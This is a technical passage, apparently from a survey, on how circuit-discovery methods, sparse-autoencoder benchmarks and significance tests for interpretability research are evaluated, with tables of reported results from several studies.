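The replacement value matters most when researchers use a published circuit as an answer key. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose workings were known because a tool called Tracr had compiled it from a short program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same on every prompt. Resampling therefore leaves the connection's value unchanged, and the model needs the connection only under zero replacement. Conmy and colleagues had counted it as part of the true circuit while testing three discovery methods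 based on resampling, and all three seemed to fall short. After Miller and colleagues removed it from the answer key and adapted two of the methods to work on single connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

*CircuitKIT* (July 2026) compared six discovery methods on the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2, and its results show how far overlap and faithfulness can diverge. One of the methods, ACDC, cuts connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the output. Another, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of each cut from gradients, and a third, EAP-IG, averages those gradients over several steps. Overlap is the number of attention heads that the discovered and published circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either circuit.

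| Method | Recovery when swapping signals between prompts | Faithfulness, zero replacement | Overlap with published circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.429 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.429 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.500 |
| CDT | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 0.200 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 0.071 |

CDT ranks first under zero replacement but shares no heads with Wang's published circuit, while EAP-GP, which has the highest overlap with that circuit, ranks fifth. These results come from one random seed, but differences this large are unlikely to be only noise. Wang's circuit was tested using averages as the replacement values, so CDT's lack of overlap doesn't prove that its circuit is wrong.

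### Building a model around a known circuit

Tracr models have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, so a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more realistic networks to follow known circuits. They assign each part of the known circuit to a component of a new network, then train the network with three penalties:

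1. The network's answer must be correct on ordinary inputs.
2. When the experimenters swap in a signal from another input, at a part of the known circuit and at the matching component of the network, both must give the same output.
3. When they swap the signal of a component that has no assigned part, the output must not change.

Earlier training of this kind lacked the third penalty, and components outside the intended circuit affected the answers. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the "Mary and John" circuit.

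On 16 of these models, ACDC had a clearly better AUROC than subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts to keep. The two had performed about equally in earlier tests, which mostly used circuits that people had found by hand. ACDC also beat EAP, but the experiment found no clear difference between ACDC and EAP-IG. These results may not carry over to ordinary models, because the trained networks had unusually small gradients, which could put some gradient methods at a disadvantage.

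Even for these known circuits, the results depend on the replacement value. Under mean replacement, only the components in the circuit affected the output, but under zero replacement others did too. Gupta and colleagues say this could mean that the circuits are not entirely true, or that zero replacement is unreliable. The training penalty may explain the difference, because it stops a component outside the circuit from passing on anything that varies between inputs but lets it add a constant, like signal a. Zero replacement removes that constant.

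### When the worse circuit gets the better score

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a faithfulness score identifies the better of two circuits of the same size. Ten of their fourteen tasks come from InterpBench, and the other four have published circuits in ordinary language models. For each task, they created as many as 180 variants of the reference circuit by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of its components with others.

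They scored each circuit by KL divergence on 100 prompts, once with each of the three replacements. A held-out test on 100 new prompts always used resampling, with three donors per prompt, and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. For Greater-Than, a task about completing a span of years, any later year counted as correct instead. The table gives the share of pairs of variants that were misranked, meaning that the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the held-out test.

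| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John" | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring (documenting Python code) | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, choosing between two circuits by their zero-replacement scores would be slightly less accurate than tossing a coin. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on the held-out test.

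Zero replacement isn't always the worst choice, since replacing with averages misranked more pairs on the "Mary and John" task. The formula also matters. When Geng and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence with zero replacement, misranking fell from 53.4% to 24.6% on Greater-Than but rose from 19.5% to 78.7% on "Mary and John". Their logit difference measures how strongly the circuit favours correct answers but doesn't compare this with the intact model, so a circuit that exaggerates the model's preference can score too well.

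The same problem appeared with real discovery methods. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a version of subnetwork probing 30 times per task, and compared circuits only with others from the same method. On the four tasks in ordinary language models, KL divergence with resampling misranked from 13.2% of pairs (subnetwork probing) to 24.4% (EAP-IG). Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of only 0.9 to 2 points. Because the comparisons were within each method, they concern which of its circuits to report and don't directly show that a different method would rank first.

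To find out why the score fails, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the intact model's signals on connections outside them. They tried up to 50 selections of connections for each pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both the prompts used for the search and the held-out prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

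This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the errors, since the circuits stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about how often those signals are the main cause, because the pairs were selected and a search with 50 attempts may reverse many close comparisons, including correct ones. Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new score because the restored signals may give a circuit information that it could not compute itself.

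### Is the held-out test a fair judge?

The held-out test uses resampling, so it favours resampling over the other replacements. In the example with signals a and b, this test would rank b higher, and a score based on zero replacement would misrank the pair. If the test used zero replacement instead, the resampling score would be wrong. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore shows that the two replacements often disagree about circuits, but it can't show by itself which one is right. No test of this kind is neutral, because a circuit can't run unless something fills the other connections.

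Geng and colleagues defend their choice by noting that the known InterpBench circuits agree with the intact model on 97% to 100% of held-out answers, and that agreement generally falls as they swap out more of a circuit. This is reassuring, but the InterpBench models were also trained by swapping signals between inputs, so their circuits ought to do well under resampling. In the ordinary models, the published "Mary and John" circuit reaches 99% agreement, but the Docstring circuit reaches only 34%.

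Some of the misranking under resampling is probably noise. The median loss across the four tasks was one percentage point, which is three answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. Noise cannot explain a 25-point loss, however. KL divergence and agreement also measure different things, since a small shift in probability can change the top answer when two answers are almost equally likely.

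The test also provides little evidence about mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could reproduce the model's answers without containing the computation the model uses. This limitation is acceptable to a researcher who needs only a small circuit that gives the same answers, not an explanation of how the model works.

### Comparing methods over many circuit sizes

Mueller and colleagues score discovery methods instead of single circuits in their benchmark, MIB. They start from a ratio:

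faithfulness = (circuit − everything replaced) / (intact model − everything replaced),

where each term is a logit difference. The ratio is 1 if the circuit matches the model, and it can exceed 1 or fall below 0. They compute it at ten circuit sizes and plot the results as a curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1 at every size and another's have 1.4, the second method wins on CPR by 1.4 to 1, and the first wins on CMD by 0 to 0.4.

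Both areas mostly reflect large circuits, because sizes from 20% to 100% of the connections take up four fifths of the curve's width, while sizes up to 5% take up a twentieth. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they contain half the connections, then improve steadily, would get a CMD of 0.75, the same as a random ranking on GPT-2. The curve itself is therefore more useful to someone looking for a small circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scored circuits with 5% of the connections. Of the 59 that EAP found, 17 had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the kind of data they came from, and four were no better than replacing everything.

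Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known "Mary and John" circuit, following InterpBench, and used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked the model's connections. The table compares these AUROC scores with CMD scores on the same task in two ordinary models. Scoring always used donor signals, while the methods used either donor signals or averages to find the connections.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
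|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (steps between internal signals) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with donors | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (steps between inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact replacement of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

One version of EAP-IG is first or close to first in every column. The exact method has the best CMD on GPT-2 but ranks the known connections worse than chance. Which version of EAP is better also depends on the metric. EAP with donor values does much better on CMD than EAP with averages, which Mueller and colleagues expected because the scoring also uses donor values. On the known circuit, EAP with averages does slightly better.

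The known circuit is a single small model, so the result on it shouldn't override the others. A random order should score 0.5 on average, so the 0.44 in the table suggests that small differences in this column mean little. But the exact method's 0.28 is harder to dismiss, and is a reason not to treat the CMD on GPT-2 as a measure of whether a method finds the right connections.

MIB did not test ACDC, and other studies disagree on how it compares with EAP-IG. The two were indistinguishable on InterpBench, while EAP-IG did much better on all three measures in *CircuitKIT*. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on a copying task, where ACDC recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy and EAP-IG 2% to 15%, with circuits of equal size in four models. These studies differ in task, model and circuit size as well as in metric, so we can't tell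 how much of the disagreement comes from the metric alone.

### Is there one correct list of connections?

Using AUROC or overlap assumes that a circuit has a single correct list of connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this assumption in June 2026 on five models from Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. The models had to copy a sequence. After seeing "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C" again, a model should continue with "D". For each model, the researchers ran ACDC three times on each of five sets of words (common, rare, two of intermediate frequency and a mixture), which gave 75 circuits.

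In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs on the same group of words. Yet each circuit's accuracy on the other circuits' test data was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own. Connections that ACDC selected for only one group of words helped almost as much on the other groups. In the four larger models, keeping only the connections selected for all five groups reduced performance, but adding those selected for three or four groups recovered 99% of the loss.

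A test that never finds differences would give the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of the models. Here the circuits for the two rules overlapped little, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

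The shared connections include most of the attention heads already known to carry out copying, so the circuits are not arbitrary. Plausibly, the model has a stable core surrounded by many interchangeable connections, and ACDC keeps a somewhat different set of these each time. The experiments cannot establish whether the model uses several parallel routes or ACDC is unstable. They also cover only copying and, in less detail, subject-verb agreement.

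The number of connections in a circuit also depends on how researchers run it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even those the discovery method rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the connections common to all five groups of words, accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85. Geng and colleagues had a similar problem with InterpBench, whose known circuits specify components. To reproduce one of them as a set of connections, they had to expand a list of 30 to 587.

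Scoring against a single list of correct connections can lower a method's score for a harmless choice. If a model can send the same information along either of two connections and the list contains only one, a method that finds the other gets a false positive and a miss. A fairer benchmark would repeat the discovery several times and require only the connections that most runs select. It would then run each method's circuit on new prompts, with the rejected connections removed, to check whether the connections it chose outside the required set work just as well.

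## Sparse autoencoders: proxy scores tested against known features

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the concepts that a language model uses, because nobody has a list of them. A researcher looking for a circuit, by contrast, can at least list every connection in the model.

An SAE approximates the model's activity at one point, a list of numbers x, by a sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b,

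where each d is a direction, each z is the strength of that direction on the current input, and b is a constant. The SAE's encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder holds the directions. Training brings the sum close to x while keeping most strengths at zero. One public SAE has about 16,000 directions and uses about 125 of them at a time.

An SAE can closely match a model's activity with directions that the model does not use. Suppose a model has one direction for French text and another for legal text. An SAE could learn these two, or it could add a third for French legal text. Both versions reproduce the activity perfectly, but the second is sparser because it needs one active direction for a French contract instead of two. Training would favour the second version, although the model has no direction for French legal text. Researchers therefore score SAEs by what the directions let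 them do.

### The SAEBench scores

Most of these scores come from *SAEBench* (2025), the standard test suite for SAEs. Besides measuring how well an SAE reconstructs the activity, it includes the following tests:

- **Sparse probing:** the researcher picks the k directions that best distinguish texts with some property, such as being in French, and measures how accurately a simple classifier detects the property from those k alone.
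- **Sae-probes:** this later version of sparse probing uses 113 datasets instead of five.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** the researcher trains a classifier for profession on data where profession always coincides with gender, switches off the N directions most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** the researcher switches off the N directions that matter most to a classifier for one profession, and measures how much more this harms that classifier than the classifiers for other professions.
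- **RAVEL:** the researcher edits directions to change one fact that the model gives about a city, such as its country, and checks that other facts, such as its language, stay the same.
- **Autointerp:** one language model describes what a direction responds to, and a second uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it.

### Rescoring the same SAE

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a critical audit by one of SAEBench's own authors, tests these scores in three ways.

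The first test scored one SAE five times, changing only the random seed, which controls choices such as the data each test samples. The SAE has about 65,000 directions and takes its input from Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model. A perfectly repeatable score would be the same all five times.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
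| Sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column applies to two SAEs that a researcher has scored once each:

smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s,

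where s is the standard deviation and 2.776 is the 95% cut-off for an estimate from five runs. Averaging over three seeds per SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3s by Chanin's general formula, although the text of the audit gives 1.6s.

Chanin's main table leaves out TPP at its standard cut-off of N = 10, where the deviation is 39% of the mean. At that cut-off, the formula gives a smallest reliable difference of 0.039, which is larger than the SAE's score of 0.025.

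Removing the noise does not make the scores agree. Chanin also ran five seeds on a second SAE, with about 16,000 directions, for the same layer of Gemma.

| Score | 16,000 directions | 65,000 directions | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.871 | 0.852 | Smaller SAE |
| Sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.806 | 0.800 | Smaller SAE |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | Smaller SAE |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 | Larger SAE |
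| Autointerp | 0.820 | 0.839 | Larger SAE |

With five seeds per SAE, the variation between seeds is too small to explain any of these gaps. Researchers have reason to choose the smaller SAE for detecting a property with a few directions, and the larger one for finding directions that a person can interpret.

### Following scores through training

For the second test, Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma and scored 28 snapshots of each. Two of the SAEs used BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs. The other two used Matryoshka training, in which the first few thousand directions must also reconstruct the activity on their own.

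Sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerp and the combined RAVEL score all rose during training. At its standard cut-off of 10, SCR fell on both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens. TPP rose on all four SAEs at a cut-off of 10 but fell on all four at cut-offs of 50 and above, so the cut-off alone determines whether training appears to help.

Chanin treats a falling score as a clear fault in the metric. That is probably right, but the fall alone doesn't prove it. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and an SAE could improve on both while separating concepts less cleanly, as the French contract example shows.

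The snapshots also show how well each score separates the four SAEs. For reconstruction error, the spread between SAEs was 14 times the variation between snapshots of the same SAE. This ratio was 5 to 7 for sae-probes and 1.8 for autointerp. Reconstruction error therefore separates the SAEs most reliably, but it is the least informative about whether the directions are correct.

### Which SAE wins

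The four SAEs in that test differed a lot, and the scores ranked them in broadly similar orders, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.44 between rankings. Researchers more often compare small changes to one design, so Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested groups of directions each training step used, from one to four. For these, the average correlation was 0.08, so the ranking on one score barely predicted the ranking on another. Even two versions of the same score, sparse probing at k = 1 and at k = 10, had a correlation of −0.4.

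One explanation is that the four SAEs are equally good and the differences in their scores are noise. To check, Chanin trained each SAE with three different seeds and compared which one ranked first each time. On nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at their standard cut-offs and sparse probing at k = 1, every seed produced a different winner. A study that trained each SAE only once and reported one of these nine scores would have picked a winner that depended on the seed.

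Chance alone would produce three different winners 38% of the time, or on about 13 of 34 scores. The count of nine therefore shows only that these scores may carry no information about such small changes. Nine other scores ranked the same SAE first all three times, compared with about two expected by chance, but even these disagreed with each other. Reconstruction error always ranked the one-group SAE first, while sae-probes at k = 5 always ranked the two-group SAE first. More seeds may not resolve this disagreement, because the two scores measure different things.

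### Synthetic data with known features

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, experimenters need planted ground truth, in this case activity whose true features they chose themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate such activity without a language model:

1. Give each of 16,384 features a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. With so many more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap slightly.
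2. For each sample, draw which features are present. The most common ones appear in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%, and some tend to appear together.
3. Apply a hierarchy to about two thirds of the features. "Dog" can appear only when "animal" does, and never together with "bird".
4. Give each feature that is present a random strength, multiply its direction by that strength, and add up the results.

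About 34 features are present in an average sample. The SAE receives only the final sum and has 4,096 directions to reconstruct it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately give the SAE fewer directions than there are true features, because they expect the same to be true of any SAE trained on a language model.

They use two main scores to compare an SAE with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each SAE direction with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the best total match, and averages the cosine similarity within pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. The second score, F1, treats each direction as a detector for its closest feature:

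F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the direction's activations that occur when the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the direction activates.

The best sparsity for an SAE depends on which of the two truth scores is used. As the number of active directions rose from 15 to 45, F1 fell steadily on four of the five designs Chanin tested, so the sparsest setting had the best F1. MCC rose slightly or levelled off over the same range. The scores differ because F1 is lowered when a direction activates while its feature is absent, which happens more often when more directions are active, whereas MCC depends only on where the directions point. F1 is therefore more relevant for building a detector, and MCC for editing the model along a direction.

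Ranking the SAEs by reconstruction gave yet another order. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their directions one at a time, explained the most variance in the activity but did badly on both truth scores. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, except when very sparse, even though they reconstructed the activity poorly.

### Comparing the proxies with the truth

For the third part of the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data (five designs at seven sparsity levels each) and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Autointerp requires real text and RAVEL requires a real language model, so neither could be included. The table gives Spearman correlations across the 35 SAEs.

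| Proxy | Cut-off | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

Sparse probing tracks MCC fairly well, especially for concepts that combine several features, such as "the letter L", which might combine features for the capital and lowercase letters. But it distinguishes poorly between good SAEs. At k = 16, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

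At its standard cut-off, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, whose directions and strengths are exactly those of the 4,096 most common features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR looks acceptable at this cut-off only when the perfect SAE is left out. One likely reason for the low ranking is that a perfect SAE has a single direction for the unwanted property, so switching off ten directions also removes nine others, some of which the classifier may need. This would also explain why better SAEs score worse at a cut-off of 500. The −0.64 probably exaggerates the problem for real SAEs, because 500 is 12% of the directions here but less than 1% of those in an SAE with 65,000.

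The verdict on TPP depends on which truth score is used. Chanin accepts a proxy that tracks either MCC or F1, and TPP passes by that rule at N = 500 because its correlation with MCC is 0.60. But Chanin also tested TPP on rare features that the SAEs were too small to cover. A good proxy should show no correlation there, yet TPP's correlation with MCC was 0.71. This is a strong reason to doubt that TPP measures how well an SAE has learned its features.

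Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable score. But in a smaller experiment in the same audit, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE so that each strength multiplied the wrong direction, which made the sum meaningless. Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp hardly changed, because all three use only the strengths. SCR fell from 0.21 to about zero, TPP from 0.05 to almost zero, and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29. A researcher who plans to edit a model therefore needs RAVEL or a similar score as well as sae-probes.

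### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that could learn only part of what an SAE normally learns. One version kept its decoder fixed at random directions, and another kept its encoder fixed at random values. A "soft-frozen" version could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

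| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, k = 1 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE in every column, so Korznikov and colleagues go too far when they write that these baselines match trained SAEs. Across three layers from two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Still, the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if the scores depended mainly on finding the right directions.

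Sparse probing never uses the decoder, so the random decoder's good result is less surprising after Chanin's shuffling test. The random encoder is a better test of that score. It reached 0.638, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which is more than half of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. This can happen because, among tens of thousands of random directions, some will match a concept by luck.

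The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a true feature orthogonal to that starting point. That is a better match than many trained SAEs achieve on synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues also raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which lowers the possible match to about 0.31. The RAVEL score fell only to 0.681, so their main point about that score still holds.

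For ordinary SAEs trained on the data from *SynthSAEBench*, explained variance was a poor guide to how well they recovered the true features. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of directions active on every input, explained 0.897 of the variance with 20 active directions. A BatchTopK SAE with 100 explained nearly the same amount, 0.891. But when recovery was measured by the average similarity between each true feature and its closest direction, the TopK SAE scored 0.644 and the BatchTopK SAE 0.489.

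In these runs, Matryoshka recovered the features worst of four designs, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it best of five. The two teams used different ground-truth scores, training settings and sparsity levels, and only one tested TopK. Tests on the same data can therefore rank a design differently even when the features are known.

### Automatic descriptions of features

Autointerp was among the steadier scores in Chanin's reseeding test, but that figure is an average over 1,000 directions. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, looked at the scores of individual directions in SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, two open language models. They compared four ways of scoring a description:

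- **Simulation:** a language model predicts how strongly the direction activates, and the score is the correlation with the real strengths.
- **Detection:** the model sorts texts into those that activate the direction and those that don't.
- **Fuzzing:** the model judges whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the direction.
- **Purity:** the model labels which texts express the described concept, and the score is the average precision when the texts are ranked by activation strength.

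They then changed one part of the procedure at a time and computed the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between directions. A value of 1 means every direction keeps its score, and values below 0.5 are usually considered poor. Each cell lists the value for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
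|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description has little effect on any score except fuzzing. The same model wrote the new wordings and scored them, which may make the scores look steadier than they are. Detection scores also stay stable when a different model writes the description. But drawing a new sample of ten example texts from the 100 that activate a direction most changes all four scores substantially. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring directions on one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as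 two random sets of ten would.

Some of the change between text collections may be real, since a direction for programming code should score differently on Wikipedia. That difference in content can't explain why the top ten by simulation also didn't match between the Pile and C4, which are both mostly general web text.

van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the procedure causes more variation than the SAE's design does, so comparisons between papers may reflect differences in procedure. For papers that used different text collections, this is a serious problem. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four collections. A comparison within one paper is safer than the table suggests, because errors on individual directions largely cancel out when researchers average over hundreds of them. On Pythia, average detection scores stayed between 0.66 and 0.69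 across the same collections. The people most at risk are those who use the scores to choose particular directions to study or edit.

### Do synthetic features resemble real ones?

The case against SCR and TPP rests partly on synthetic data, and nobody knows whether a language model's features resemble the ones in *SynthSAEBench*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they had no way of knowing how many features to include or how strongly to correlate them. They also assume that every feature is a linear direction, which may not be true of all concepts.

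They offer two kinds of evidence that the data is realistic enough. First, SAEs trained on it behave in three ways that researchers had already seen with language models. BatchTopK and JumpReLU, another popular design, perform almost equally well. SAE directions make worse detectors than classifiers trained directly on the activity, with an F1 of at most about 0.88 compared with 0.97. Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction. Unlike the other two matches, this last one is partly circular as support for the synthetic data, because the language-model evidence for it comes from SAEBench scores and the synthetic data is then used to judge SAEBench.

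Second, they changed the overlap between directions, the correlations, the frequency and strength of features, and the depth of the hierarchy. Matryoshka usually still had the best truth scores and Matching Pursuit the best reconstruction. In one exception, the oldest and simplest design had the best MCC when feature strengths varied widely.

Chanin repeated part of the audit on three altered versions of the data, with five newly trained SAEs for each. SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10, and Chanin cites this swing as a reason to avoid SCR. Sparse probing's correlation varied about as much, at 0.90, 0.00 and 1.00. Five SAEs are too few for a reliable correlation, so neither swing is strong evidence. The comparison is more convincing when it includes the perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones, which puts sparse probing between 0.68 and 1.00 and SCR between 0.13 and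 0.64. All the altered versions still build the activity from straight directions, so they can't show how either score would behave if a language model stores some concepts in another form.

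## Telling a real difference between methods from noise

Chanin rescored one SAE with new random seeds to learn how large a gap between scores must be to distinguish it from noise. Many of the comparisons in earlier sections had no such threshold. If one attribution method scores 0.04 higher than another on a few hundred inputs, it might score lower on a different few hundred.

A significance test estimates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call the gap significant when this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. But what counts as "equally good" depends on what varied in the experiment.

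### What the experiment repeats

The result of a comparison between methods can change with the inputs, the random choices inside a method (LIME deletes words at random, for example), the random choices in training the model, or the task. An experiment supports conclusions only about what it has sampled.

| What the experimenters repeat | What they can generalise to |
|---|---|
| Inputs | New inputs of the same kind, on the same trained model |
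| Runs of the method with new seeds | New runs of the method, on the same model and inputs |
| Training runs with new seeds | Other models trained in the same way |
| Tasks or datasets | Similar tasks, if the ones tested are a fair sample |

Testing on more inputs can't make up for testing only one model. Suppose the gap between two methods varies from one trained model to the next with a standard deviation of 0.03, and from one input to the next with a standard deviation of 0.20. With 10,000 inputs on one model, the error due to inputs is 0.002, but the error due to the model is still 0.03. With 200 fresh inputs on each of five models, the combined error is about 0.015, which is half as large with a tenth as many inputs.

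Retraining a large language model five times is usually too expensive. A developer auditing one deployed model doesn't need to retrain it, because the verdict only has to hold for that model. But a paper that recommends a method for models in general needs results from several training runs, even if a p-value computed over inputs is small.

### Why to pair by input

Some inputs are hard for every method, so if experimenters score method A on one set of reviews and method B on another, the difference in difficulty between the sets adds noise. They can cancel most of that noise by scoring both methods on the same reviews and subtracting one score from the other.

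Pairing, which means scoring both methods on the same inputs, helps more when the two methods' scores are more strongly correlated. If both sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of r, pairing reduces the variance of the average gap to (1 − r) times its value with separate inputs. At a correlation of 0.9, an unpaired experiment would need ten times as many inputs per method for the same precision.

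### Five tests on the same twelve inputs

Suppose we score two methods, A and B, on twelve inputs. A beats B by 0.01 on the first, 0.02 on the second and so on up to 0.11 on the eleventh, then loses by 0.18 on the twelfth. A's average lead is 0.04. The five tests that retrieval researchers most often use give very different p-values for these differences.

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its estimated error:

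t = average difference / (s/√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of inputs. Here s is 0.076, so t is 1.82. For twelve inputs, a value that far from zero in either direction has a probability of 0.096.

The permutation test assumes that if the methods were interchangeable, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Twelve differences have 4,096 possible patterns of signs, and 424 of these give an average of at least 0.04 in either direction, so p is 0.104. With more inputs there are too many patterns to list, so researchers sample them at random.

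For the bootstrap, the experimenters draw twelve differences at random from the original twelve, allowing repeats, and record the average. They repeat this many times and shift the averages so that they centre on zero. The p-value is the fraction of shifted averages that are at least 0.04 away from zero, which is about 0.05.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the order of the differences, not their exact sizes. It ranks them from smallest to largest, ignoring the sign, and adds up the ranks separately for wins and losses. A's single loss is the largest of the 12 differences, so the losses total 12 and the wins 66. A split at least this uneven occurs in 140 of the 4,096 possible sign patterns, so p is 0.034.

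The sign test counts only wins. If each of the twelve comparisons were a coin flip, one method or the other would win at least eleven in 26 of the 4,096 equally likely patterns, so p is 0.006.

| Test | What it uses | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Average and spread of the differences | 0.096 |
| Permutation | Average difference | 0.104 |
| Bootstrap | Average difference | about 0.05 |
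| Wilcoxon | Order of the differences by size, and their signs | 0.034 |
| Sign | Number of wins | 0.006 |

At the 5% level, A is significantly better by the last two tests but not by the first two. If A had lost the twelfth input by 0.66 instead of 0.18, the two methods would have had the same average, but the p-values from the Wilcoxon and sign tests would not have changed. So a researcher who reports average scores should test the average. The sign test suits someone who only wants to know which method wins on most inputs.

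### Two simulations, opposite advice

Nobody knows whether two real search engines are equally good, which makes it hard to count a test's mistakes on real data. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, solved this by simulating scores:

1. Take the scores of two systems from a past TREC campaign on the same queries.
2. Fit a distribution to each system's scores, and a separate model of how the two scores vary together from query to query.
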